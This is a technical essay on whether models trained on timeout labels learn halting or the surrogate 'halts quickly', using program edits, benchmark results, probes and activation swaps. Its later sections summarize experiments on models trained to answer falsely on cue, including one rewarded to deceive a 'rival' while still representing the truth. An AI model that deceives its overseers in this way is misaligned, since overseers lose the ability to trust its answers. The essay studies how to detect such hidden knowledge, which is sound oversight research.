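The prompt should also say that any finite number of steps counts, because "finishes" can mean "finishes in practice", and "no" is then a sensible answer for the loop to 10^100. It also helps to ask the same model, in a separate session, whether each program halts within a million steps. "Yes" answers to that question should drop off for programs that run longer than a million steps. If they don't, the model can't estimate running times well enough to have learned the surrogate "halts quickly" in any precise form.

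### Editing the run without changing the answer, and the reverse

A sweep needs a program with a suitable loop bound, but edits work on almost any program. One edit adds the adversary's delay, a long counting loop at the start. Another removes the halt, and two more serve as controls.

| Edit | Does the program still halt? | Does it halt within t steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fast program with a loop of 10^100 passes | Yes | No longer |
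| Start it with a loop of 10 passes | Yes | Still yes |
| Put the loop of 10^100 passes in a branch that never runs | Yes | Still yes |
| In a slow halter, replace the final stop with an endless loop | No | No, as before |

Suppose the long delay changes 40 per cent of a model's answers from "halts" to "never halts", the long loop that never runs changes 15 per cent, and the short delay changes 5 per cent. Then about 25 of the 40 points come from the delay itself, 10 from the presence of a huge loop in the code, and 5 from adding any line at all.

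Edits can also shorten a run. If a program halts only after a loop counts to 10^100, replacing the loop with an instruction that sets the counter to 10^100 makes the program halt quickly. A model that has learned "halts quickly" instead of "halts" should then change its answer from "never halts" to "halts".

The tester does not need to know whether a program halts to use these delaying or shortening edits, because they do not change the right answer. The edits can therefore be applied to programs that nobody has settled, such as Antihydra. If the model's verdict changes after an edit, one of its two answers is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which from the change alone.

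Another test is to edit a slow halter so that it never halts. The original and the edited copy do exactly the same things for the first million steps, so a model that tells them apart is using information about what happens later. The edit should be hard to spot, since an obvious endless loop at the end of the code gives the answer away. For example, changing the target of the "add 2" loop from 10^100 to 10^100 + 1 removes the halt by altering one digit.

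Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used matched pairs for a related question, whether a program runs without errors such as dividing by zero. They made five faulty versions of each of 491 valid programs, with a different kind of error in each version. They also gave models the formal rules of the language and then changed some of those rules, such as making + mean subtraction. The open-source models they tested did especially badly under the changed rules and tended to use the symbols' usual meanings instead.

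The same idea would work for halting. Suppose a loop starts with i at 0 and replaces i with i + 1 as long as i is below 10. If the rules swap the meanings of + and −, the loop never ends, even though the program's text is unchanged. A model that still answers "halts" has recognized a familiar loop and ignored the rules, which would mean it has learned neither "halts quickly" nor "halts".

### Lengthening and shortening proofs

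For proofs, the tester takes a statement that the labeler can prove within the proof budget and joins it to a true but tedious sum. The tester then runs the labeler again to check that it no longer finds a proof, since showing that a particular search fails is easy, while showing that no short proof exists is usually very hard.

The test that joins a provable statement to a long, correct sum has two controls. The first uses a short, correct sum instead, which should keep the proof within the budget. The second changes one digit of the long sum, which makes the combined statement false. A model that has learned the intended concept answers "provable" when the sum is correct and "not provable" when it is wrong. A model that has learned "has a short proof" instead also answers "not provable" for the long, correct sum.

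The tester can also take a theorem whose known proof exceeds the budget and let the labeler and the model assume a lemma from that proof. If the theory T already proves the lemma, assuming it doesn't change whether the theorem is provable, but the labeler may now find a proof. A model that has learned the surrogate should switch its answer from "not provable" to "provable".

A weak reasoner may also switch its answer, because a good lemma makes the theorem easier to understand. A lemma that reports the result of a long routine calculation is a more informative test, since it saves many steps but gives little insight. The tester should also try an unrelated lemma of the same length, in case the model treats any added lemma as a hint that the answer is "provable".

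A test should score a model's verdicts separately from its confidence. Suppose that lengthening a proof lowers the model's stated probability that a statement is provable from 0.95 to 0.60. Its verdict is still "provable", but it is much less confident. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 would reverse the verdict even though the probability barely changed.

Some loss of confidence is also reasonable. If a model is 99.99 per cent sure of each of a thousand sums, it should be only about 90 per cent sure that all of them are right. If the sums are joined to a statement it believes with probability 0.95, its confidence in the combined statement should be about 0.86. A fall to 0.30 would need another explanation. A lemma may reasonably raise the model's confidence if the model wasn't sure that the theorem had a proof, because the lemma is evidence that it does. If the model already judged the theorem provable,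 its verdict should stay the same.

### Surface cues, memorized programs and missing answers

A model trained on timeout labels may have learned to react to large constants instead of estimating running time. Its answers on four loops are enough to tell which it learned.

| Loop | Largest constant | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Count to 100 in steps of 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Count to 10^100 in steps of 10^98 | 10^100 | 100 |
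| Seven nested loops, each counting to 100 | 100 | 10^14 |
| Count to 10^100 in steps of 1 | 10^100 | 10^100 |

A model that reacts to large constants gets both loops containing 10^100 wrong, including the one that ends after 100 passes. A model that has learned a time limit gets the nested loops wrong and the 100-pass loops right. The false labels cause both faults, but the faults need different fixes. Adding fast programs with large constants to the training set would weaken the reaction to constants but would not change the learned time limit.

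A model may have seen published test programs, or their answers, in training, and could then answer from memory. As a precaution, Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, built new functions by combining old ones. Sultan and colleagues report that replacing the names of functions and variables didn't lower models' scores on a related benchmark, which counts against simple recall but doesn't rule out recall of a program's structure. Comments in a program can also reveal the answer, so Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) removed them in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*.

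Li and colleagues found a possible sign of memorization when they compared two ways of asking DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for ranking functions. In one, the model wrote the function directly. In the other, it filled in gaps in the program with code and checks, and they know of no public benchmark that uses this format. The direct format solved more of the 358 programs after one attempt (312 against 302) but fewer after three (326 against 331). They suggest that its early lead may come from the benchmark being in the training data.

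Missing answers can look like a learned time limit. A model tracing a slow program may run out of output space before it reaches a verdict. If a tester counts missing answers as errors, accuracy will then fall as running time grows. After Bayer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of program analysis and let it reason before answering, its accuracy on programs without a fault fell from 90.7 to 78.0 per cent, entirely because of responses that ran out of space. Among responses that contained a verdict, accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 90.8 per cent compared with 91.2. A tester should therefore record "no answer" separately from "never halts".

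### What existing evaluations can reveal

Sultan and colleagues, the *CWM* paper, Medley and Manolios, Bayer and colleagues, and Li and colleagues tested language models on program termination. None reports how long the terminating programs run, so we don't know how many programs in each set halt slowly. None of the models is known to have learned halting from timeout labels, so a good score can't show that such training is safe.

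Most of these programs also take inputs, unlike the ones above, and count as terminating only if they halt on every input. A loop that counts down from an arbitrary 32-bit integer can take more than two billion passes. If the limit is a million steps on every input, this loop is a slow halter, even though it finishes at once on the small inputs a tester might try. Sets of this kind may well contain many such loops.

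The published scores put an upper limit on how many slow halters a model could have misjudged. Sultan and colleagues report an F1 score for each class. It combines the share of programs in the class that a model identifies with the share of its claims about that class that are right. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones. About 1,527 of the 2,328 programs terminate, and 801 do not. Allowing for rounding, a score of 0.97 means that GPT-5 called at most 58 terminating programs non-terminating. Similar arithmetic gives the other limits in the table.

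| Evaluation | Model | Terminating programs | Of these, called non-terminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1,527 | At most 58 |
| HaltEval-prelim | CWM, with reasoning | 115 | At most 15 |
| Bayer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | Fewer than 1 on average |
| Bayer and colleagues | GPT-OSS 120B | 50 | At most 12 on average |

If a model had learned a time limit and applied it consistently, it would call every slow halter non-terminating, so the set could contain no more slow halters than the number in the last column. For GPT-5, a set with 100 slow halters would rule out such a limit, but one with 20 would not. Anyone could find the actual number by running the programs on large inputs and counting the steps.

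This argument is good evidence against a strict limit on all inputs, at least for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because it would be surprising if so few of the terminating loops could run for a million steps. It is much weaker evidence against a looser surrogate, "halts quickly on the inputs people usually try". That concept gives the right answer for the countdown loop, and a labeler who tests each program on a few small inputs would teach the model that concept.

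#### Sultan and colleagues: errors and conditions

GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of program. It made almost no mistakes on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on about 15 per cent of one group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by calling terminating programs non-terminating. A time limit would cause this kind of error, but so would difficulty keeping track of several threads, and there is no way to tell the two explanations apart without running times.

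The checker rejected most of GPT-5's non-termination witnesses, so it is unclear how the model reached those verdicts. An easier format gives clearer evidence by having the model write a condition on the inputs that describes exactly when the program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". A solver then checks whether the condition is equivalent to one that people worked out by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87 per cent of 40 short programs right on a single try, and about 77 per cent of another 40 whose conditions involve squares or products.

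Conditions of this kind could expose a time limit. Take a loop that runs forever when x is negative and otherwise counts down from x. A model with a million-step limit should answer "x is negative or greater than about a million", and the solver would reject that. Sultan and colleagues report that the errors on the second set were mainly leaving out a check that the program makes before the loop and covering only some of the inputs that make the program run forever. Neither is the error a time limit would produce. This is probably the most direct evidence about the surrogate in their study, although they designed the format for another purpose and used only small programs.

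#### HaltEval-prelim: a timeout in the scoring

HaltEval-prelim, the benchmark in *CWM*, has 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating Python programs. Llama-3-70B translated them from C programs with known answers, and the developers checked by hand that the answers were still correct. A model earns credit for answering "does not terminate" only if it also gives an input on which the program runs forever.

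The benchmark accepts that input if the program is still running after 5 seconds and the known answer is "does not terminate". The paper gives the example of a program that takes 7.5 million years to terminate on the input 42. A model that claims this program runs forever gets no credit, even though the run would exceed the 5-second timeout, because the known answer is that the program terminates.

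The benchmark can still accept a wrong input because of the timeout. Suppose a program runs forever only on −1, and a model answers 10^12, on which the program halts after an hour. The benchmark accepts this answer, so a model that fails to distinguish slow runs from endless ones can score well on the non-terminating half. The developers acknowledge that scores may be higher than a perfect judge would give, but never lower.

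CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 0.94 when it reasoned at length and 0.37 when it answered directly. Qwen3-32B scored 0.94 and 0.49. Always answering "terminates" scores 0.5, but the low direct scores don't necessarily mean that the models' verdicts were worse than guessing, since a correct "does not terminate" scores nothing unless the model also gives a suitable input. If a model had learned "halts within a fixed time limit", more time to think should not remove that limit, so gains this large suggest that weak reasoning caused much of the trouble with direct answers. But longer reasoning also helps a model search for an input, and the benchmark doesn't score verdicts and inputs separately.

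#### Two tests of 2026 models

Bayer and colleagues tested 14 models on 100 termination tasks from SV-COMP, half of them with programs that terminate. They asked only for a verdict and switched off extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.5 per cent of the programs that terminate and 89.0 per cent of those that don't.

Most models more often mistook non-terminating programs for terminating ones, the opposite of the error a time limit makes. In one run across all 14 models, Bayer and colleagues counted 136 such mistakes and 31 of the reverse. Mistral Large 3 got every terminating program right but only 47.5 per cent of the non-terminating ones. Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the mistakes, and it attributed 66 of the 136 to confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate". In one such program, a loop ends when an arbitrary input is 1, and the models overlooked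 that the input might never be 1.

GPT-OSS 120B showed the pattern expected of a model that tests whether a program halts within a time limit. It identified every non-terminating program but got only 76.5 per cent of the terminating ones right, and 58.3 per cent of those with more than 100 lines. This does not establish that it had learned "halts quickly", because the errors may have another cause. Across all models, the classifier attributed 23 of the 31 wrong "does not terminate" verdicts to a misunderstanding of the task. The prompt defined termination as every path reaching the end of the program, which a model might interpret as excluding a program that stops early with an error. Varying a loop bound would be a simple way to check whether running time affects the verdicts.

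Li and colleagues tested whether newer models can prove that programs terminate. In their RAINFALL system, a language model proposes a ranking function, and a verification tool checks it and reports what went wrong, for up to six attempts. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 C programs terminate, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, the winner of the 2026 competition. On the 170 programs they used to compare models, GPT-5.5 solved 163, DeepSeek 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 160.

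A valid ranking function covers long runs as well as short ones, so these models can evidently produce arguments that don't depend on running time. But every program in the set terminates, so a score for verdicts alone would have been meaningless. The results therefore can't show whether a model uses such an argument when asked for a quick yes or no.

RAINFALL's time limit also caused some failures, because it rejected a proposed ranking function if the verification tool needed more than 60 seconds. For three of the nine programs that DeepSeek failed to solve in the smaller set, the tool accepted the proposed function when given 600 seconds. A dataset that recorded these proposals as invalid would contain three false labels.

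#### The ACL2s study: harder proofs without longer runs

Medley and Manolios asked two open models to prove that functions terminate in ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a recursive function only if it is proved to terminate. They collected 42 functions from a university course and past competitions. GPT-OSS 120B, the stronger model, proved 70 per cent of the course problems and 93 per cent of the competition problems. The prover's built-in analysis proved 65 and 63 per cent.

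They then "stacked" functions in pairs. A stacked function takes an extra yes-or-no input that determines which of the two original functions it runs. Adding the ranking functions of the two parts gives a ranking function for the stacked function. The model still often failed on stacked functions whose parts it could handle.

Medley and Manolios chose ten difficult stacked functions and gave the model 20 attempts at each part. If it proved one part 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, it should prove the combination about 40 per cent of the time by treating the parts separately. On seven of the ten functions, the model did no better than such an estimate, and usually worse, even when the prompt explained how to split the problem. They attribute the better results on the other three to chance.

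Stacking makes a proof more complicated without making any run longer, because only one part runs. The failures therefore show a weakness in reasoning when running time is held equal, which is one half of the crossed design. The study can't test the other half, because every function terminates and success means finding a proof, so the model never has to decide whether a function halts.

Sultan and colleagues leave it to future work to test models on programs edited without changing their behavior. Much of the material for such a test already exists. Someone could run the terminating programs in any of these sets on fixed inputs, count the steps, and report a model's accuracy by running time. Adding a delay to each program would supply as many slow-halting programs as the test requires.

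## Looking for the surrogate inside the model

Suppose a model trained on timeout labels answers "never halts" for the loop to 10^100, and editing the program shows that running time is the cause. The model may have only an estimate of running time, which it compares with a limit. Or its internal computation may establish that the loop ends, and training on the labels may have trained it to answer "never halts" anyway. Its answers would look the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a trainer because in the second case the right answer is already inside the model and may only need to be read out. This is an instance of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally when its overseers can't check the answer.

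### Reading a concept from the activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses the activations from one layer to predict a property of the input, such as whether a program halts. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a cutoff. Fitting a probe doesn't change the model.

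The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0.

To look for halting, a tester fits a probe on fast halters and programs that provably never halt, where "halts" and "halts within t steps" agree. The tester then applies the probe to slow halters and their never-halting twins. The slow halters score higher than the twins if the probe measures halting, but both groups get low scores that don't separate them if it measures "halts within t steps".

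A separate probe estimates the logarithm of the running time. It should be fitted only on fast halters that the model calls "halts". If the data included programs that never halt, with "infinite" as their running time, the probe could succeed by detecting the model's verdict. For proofs, the matching quantity is the number of steps left. *LeanProgress* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict it from successful Lean proofs. But training a model to output a quantity is easier than finding that quantity in a model trained for something else.

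Such a probe may also rely on simpler features, such as the length of the input. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from a prompt whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests, and reports that prompt length alone predicts this better than chance. A running-time probe should therefore have to outperform a baseline that uses only the program's length and its largest constant.

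### Changing the represented running time

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that probes could read correctness in all six code models it tested, but pushing the activations in the "correct" direction gave no reliable improvement. To learn whether running time drives the verdict, the tester has to change the model's representation of running time and check whether the verdict changes.

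Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, explain one way to do this by comparing it to debugging. Run a program on two inputs, pause both runs, copy a variable from the second into the first, and continue. If the first run now gives the second run's output, the variable controls the output. In a language model the "variable" is a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the activations. If h(b) and h(s) are the activations for a base input b and a source input s, the swap replaces h(b) with

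h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b)),

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. A method called distributed alignment search learns R by trying swaps and adjusting R until they produce the intended change in the output.

To test for the surrogate, the tester can use a loop to 100 as the base and a loop to 10^100 as the source. The tester first looks for a subspace where the swap changes the answer to "does this halt within a million steps?" from yes to no, then makes the same swap with the question "does this ever halt?" If that answer also changes to no, it probably depends on the represented running time. Placing the question after the program helps because a model that reads from left to right then has the same activations over the program's text for both questions.

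Combined with the halting probe, the swap separates four cases, provided that both tools work as intended.

| What the model has learned | Probe's AUROC, slow halters against twins | Fast halter given a long running time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the surrogate | About 0.5 | Verdict changes to "never halts" |
| Halting, but it answers by the surrogate | Near 1 | Verdict changes to "never halts" |
| Halting, and it answers accordingly | Near 1 | Verdict stays "halts" |
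| Halting, but it lacks the skill for these programs | About 0.5 | Verdict stays "halts" |

The swapped-in activations have to come from a program that halts slowly. Activations from a program that never halts could carry over that fact, and the verdict should then change whichever concept the model uses, "halts" or "halts quickly". Swaps between two programs that halt quickly, and swaps of random subspaces of the same size, should have no effect.

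Even a swap that reliably flips the verdict can mislead. Campos and colleagues asked two open models whether code they had written was correct. In some later layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping a learned six-dimensional subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. But when the programming language changed, a probe on that subspace was barely better than chance at predicting whether the verdict was right, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58. A tester looking for running time could similarly find only where the model stores "yes" or "no". Varying the source's running time helps to rule this out, because the verdict should flip only when the running time passes roughly a million steps.

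Other researchers have altered a related quantity, the length of the model's own reasoning. *ThinkEdit* (2025) derived an activation direction for this length from 1,000 school mathematics problems. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) lengthened and shortened reasoning. Weak pushes changed accuracy by only about 1 per cent, but stronger ones sent the model into repetitive loops. These results make it plausible that a represented length can be adjusted smoothly, though how long a model reasons about a program differs from how long the program runs. Changing one could also affect the other. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), pushing activations along a direction for confidence also shortened the responses. If swapping the represented running time makes a model stop reasoning early and guess, its verdict may change for that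 reason alone.

### Models trained to be wrong on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether probes can recover an answer that a model doesn't give. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob's labels counted a sum as true only if its first digit was one too high, so 31 + 46 = 87 was labeled true and 31 + 46 = 77 was labeled false.

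Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept giving the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder version, they fitted the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about 75 per cent of the gap. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead.

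This is encouraging for a language model that could already reason about loops before it was fine-tuned on timeout labels. It is less relevant to a network trained on timeouts from scratch, like Alon and David's classifiers, because the quirky models had learned the correct labels for both easy and hard questions under Alice's name, whereas timeout labels are wrong or missing for every program that halts after the timeout.

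The design would carry over directly to halting. Using loops whose behavior is easy to prove, one could fine-tune a model to give correct answers for Alice and timeout labels for Bob. One could then fit a probe on Alice's programs that halt quickly or never halt, and apply it to Bob's programs that halt slowly. *CWM* describes a suitable model, since its weights are open and its training included step-by-step records of running programs.

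### The probe may learn the surrogate too

A probe fitted only on programs where "halts" and "halts quickly" agree could find either concept, because the data don't distinguish them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and shows how badly it can mislead.

In Jayabahu's experiment, a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival in every test. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. The model still represented the true bit, since a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

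That second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the prompt, which stated the bit. The ally-only probe doesn't always fail. It scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The labels don't determine what such a probe measures. For halting, the failure would be harder to notice, because a probe that had learned the surrogate would score about 0.5 on slow halters and their twins, not near 0, and so would a probe that had found nothing. To tell these probes apart, one would have to check whether the slow halters' scores are as low as those of ordinary programs that never halt.

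*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) suggests that probes tend to follow the model's verdict rather than the truth. Lu sampled correct and incorrect answers from four models, asked each model whether its own answer was right, and looked at cases where the model was confidently mistaken. Lu took a direction fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers in one subject, mathematics or films, and tried it on the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the cases were deliberately selected. Still, if the same holds for halting, a probe on a model that has learned the surrogate will mostly repeat the model's verdict. One way to test this, based on Lu's design, is to compare slow halters that the model calls non-halting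 with never-halting programs that it calls halting. A probe for halting should rank the slow halters higher, and a probe for the verdict should rank them lower.

Probes that need no labels can also find the surrogate, even though false labels can't mislead them. One such method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. "Halts within t steps" and its negation also have opposite answers, so the surrogate meets this condition. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found that methods of this kind tend to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. On statements about politics, most of the methods found the political leaning even though the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The size of a loop bound could easily be more prominent than whether the loop ends.

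It is better to fit the probe on cases where the concepts differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built training data in which truth differs from both likelihood and compliance with instructions. A probe trained on this data scored 0.98 on a test with personas that contradict the facts, where two earlier probes failed. The equivalent for halting is to add programs that halt slowly but have certificates of halting, such as long counting loops, to the probe's training data.

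If the probe does not also work on other kinds of programs that halt slowly, it may have learned only that counting loops end. Probes do not reliably transfer in this way. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly use nearly unrelated directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each.

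A probe can also appear to detect correctness when it is detecting difficulty. For one of Campos and colleagues' models, a probe that saw only the programming problem, before any code was written, predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.891. A probe that also saw the code scored 0.886. Both were largely detecting problems that the model tends to fail. Twin programs that differ in one digit of the loop's target are useful here because they give a probe few other differences to use.

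The choice of layer also matters. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer that performs nearly as well as the best one. Yet *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer on, but ranked their negated versions backwards until the middle layers. It seems safer to choose the layer using some slow halters set aside for the purpose.

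### When the model has no answer to find

A model may not have worked out whether a program halts, in which case a probe has no answer to recover but still returns a score. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which a good method should give middling scores. The methods they tested were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

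A correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the model has worked out the answer either. Sultan and colleagues report that the checker that rejected most of GPT-5's non-termination witnesses accepted an even smaller share from CWM (30.6 per cent) and Qwen3-32B (24.8 per cent). Some correct verdicts may rest only on a general impression of the code, and in those cases a probe could find only that impression.

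A model's activations can contain the right answer even when its written answer is wrong or missing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work in which the correct answer could be recovered from the activations of a chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong one. To check whether a probe fails because the model lacks the skill, a tester can begin with slow halters for which the model, given time, writes a valid ranking function. If the probe fails on these too, lack of skill is a poor explanation. The model may do the work only while it is writing, however, so the tester should read the activations both before and after the reasoning. Machines such as Antihydra, for which halting is an open question, make a good control, because the probe's confidence means little if it is as high for them as for the counting loops.

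### A reading that makes the labels come out true

A more general objection comes from logic. Whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to, and logicians call a choice of referents an *interpretation*. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is true under some interpretation. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this includes the earlier example of Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that it is inconsistent. Under such an interpretation, the search for a contradiction "halts" after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary whole number. The axiom comes out true because "number" has a different meaning there.

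A probe is similar. The teacher's labels are the sentences, the activations are what they are supposed to be about, and the probe is the interpretation. A probe fits well if it makes the labels come out true, whatever the model represents. This is easy to achieve, because with 4,096 activations per program, a linear probe can usually match any labels on 4,000 programs, even labels chosen by coin flip.

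Testing on new programs exposes that kind of accident, but not a reading that predicts the teacher's labels, because such a reading matches the new labels too. If the teacher runs each program for a million steps, that reading is the surrogate "halts within a million steps".

The objection still partly applies to swapping activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on an *alignment*, a choice of which parts of the network stand for which variables. If any function is allowed as the alignment, that function could recover the program's text from the activations and run the program itself. Even with a simple alignment, a swap can act through pathways that the model doesn't normally use, a risk that Campos and colleagues acknowledge.

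One reply is to limit how much the reading itself can compute. Campos and colleagues used subspaces of only six dimensions and compared them with random subspaces of the same size. For Qwen3-Coder, the learned subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75 when the programming language changed, and random subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the learned subspace captured something specific in the model. A reading should also predict the effects of swaps that weren't used to find it.

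Another reply is to fit a halting probe on a copy of the model saved before the timeout training, when it still answers correctly on slow halters, and then apply the probe unchanged to later copies. The timeout labels then have no influence on what the probe means. Jayabahu shows why the probe should not be refitted. For one version of a prompt, a probe newly fitted on conversations with allies and a probe carried over from another version both scored perfectly on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over one scored 0.986. If a carried-over probe fails, however, the model may have lost the concept or may only have moved it to other directions.

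The objection is also weaker for a tester who only wants to know which of two stated concepts determines a verdict. That test requires programs with certificates, whose right answers don't depend on the teacher. The objection still applies fully to someone who hopes to learn from a probe whether Antihydra halts, because no one can check whether the probe's reading is the intended one.

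## What correct feedback leaves undecided

A trainer can keep all the labels correct by leaving out every program for which nobody knows whether it halts. The labels can still fit "halts" and "halts quickly" equally well, so something else determines which one the model learns.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known example of this problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. In the example, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines an operation called *quus*, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has worked out fits both plus and quus, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

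"Halts within a million steps" and "halts" likewise agree on every labeled program. They differ only on programs that halt after more than a million steps, and none of those is labeled. This doesn't depend on the labeler having a time limit. For any finite set of correct labels, even if some rest on certificates, let L be the longest running time among the programs labeled "halts". Then "halts within L steps" fits every label. If the trainer adds the loop to 10^100 with a proof that it halts, L rises above 10^100, but "halts within L steps" still fits with the new L.

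The new label is still useful. A model can't trace 10^100 steps, so to judge that loop correctly for a good reason, it has to work out why the loop ends. The same reasoning covers a loop to 10^200. The surrogate with the higher limit remains logically possible, but it is no longer a shortcut.

Kripke goes further and asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus and not quus. One answer is that they are disposed to reply "125". Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long to add in a lifetime, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A trained model has similar limits. But a trainer can set most of this puzzle aside, because the definition of halting already fixes the intended concept. The trainer wants to know how the model will answer on the loop to 10^100, and a test can show that.

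### What a preference for simple rules adds

Quus is an odd rule, and a learner that prefers the simplest rule consistent with its data would reject it. "Halts" is also simple to define, since a program halts if it stops after some number of steps. The definition of "halts within a million steps" has to specify the million as well.

Suppose a learner with this preference gives "halts" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other 1/2 among all possible time limits, with limit t getting a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). These shares add up to 1. If a labeled program then halts after exactly a million steps, the learner can rule out every smaller limit. The remaining limits together have one millionth of that half, so "halts" is now a million times as probable as all of them combined.

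The advantage shrinks if the learner expects round numbers. If a limit of exactly one million started with a probability of 1/1,000, the odds in favor of "halts" would be at most 1,000 to 1. The labels also have to be correct, because a single program that halts slowly but is labeled "does not halt" would rule out "halts".

This learner has probably identified the concept the trainer means, but it still can't label every program, because halting has a simple definition but no procedure, of any length, that always answers correctly. A neural network is a procedure, so for a network the simplicity of procedures matters more than the simplicity of definitions. "Run the program for a million steps and answer no if it is still running" is a short procedure that always answers, but it tests whether a program halts quickly, not whether it halts.

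Most networks, however, judge programs from their text without running them. Either concept could then be easier to apply, depending on the program. To judge whether a counting loop halts, the network only has to detect that the counter will reach its target, but the surrogate, "halts quickly", also requires an estimate of the running time. When it takes a difficult argument to prove that a program halts, answering "no" because the run looks long is much less work than finding the argument. A preference for simple computation might therefore lead to the intended answer on slow programs that are easy to prove halt, and to the surrogate's answer on slow programs that are hard to prove halt.

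### A program that a correct labeler must leave out

An endless supply of correct labels would eventually rule out any fixed time limit, because some program labeled "halts" would run longer than that limit. But computability theory shows that the labels still need not single out the intended concept, even if the labeler has unlimited time.

Let A be a labeler that runs forever and prints labels one after another, all of them correct. A can eventually label every halting program by running all programs in parallel. To label a program "never halts", it needs a certificate, which it might look for by going through the proofs in some sound theory. From the text of A, we can build a program q that works as follows:

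1. It reconstructs its own text, using a standard programming technique.
2. It runs a built-in copy of A and reads each label that the copy prints.
3. If the copy prints "q never halts", q stops. Otherwise it keeps reading.

If A ever labeled q "never halts", q would read the label and halt, making the label false. Since A prints only correct labels, it never prints this one. So q keeps reading and never halts, and A never labels it.

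The text of q is the text of A plus a short fixed addition, so a simple program can produce q from A. Logicians call a set *productive* if there is a computable method that, given any procedure that lists only members of the set, finds a member the procedure leaves out. The set of never-halting programs is productive. The construction is closely related to the diagonal argument that finds an error in any system that always answers, but here it finds a case that a labeler with no errors leaves unlabeled.

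This gap leaves room for a surrogate that has no time limit at all.

| Program | A's label | Does it halt? | Does A never certify that it runs forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | Yes | Yes |
| Never halts, and A finds a certificate | Never halts | No | No |
| Never halts, and A finds no certificate, such as q | None | No | Yes |

The last two columns agree wherever A prints a label. A model could learn either concept and fit every label that A will ever print, so more labels from A can't show which one it has learned.

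Someone who knows that A is never wrong can still label q, because the argument above proves that q never halts. So the argument doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to label. If the trainer adds this label, the new labeler has its own unlabeled program. Automating these additions produces another program, and the construction applies to that one too. The added labels depend on trust in the previous labeler, much as a stronger theory can prove the consistency of a weaker one.

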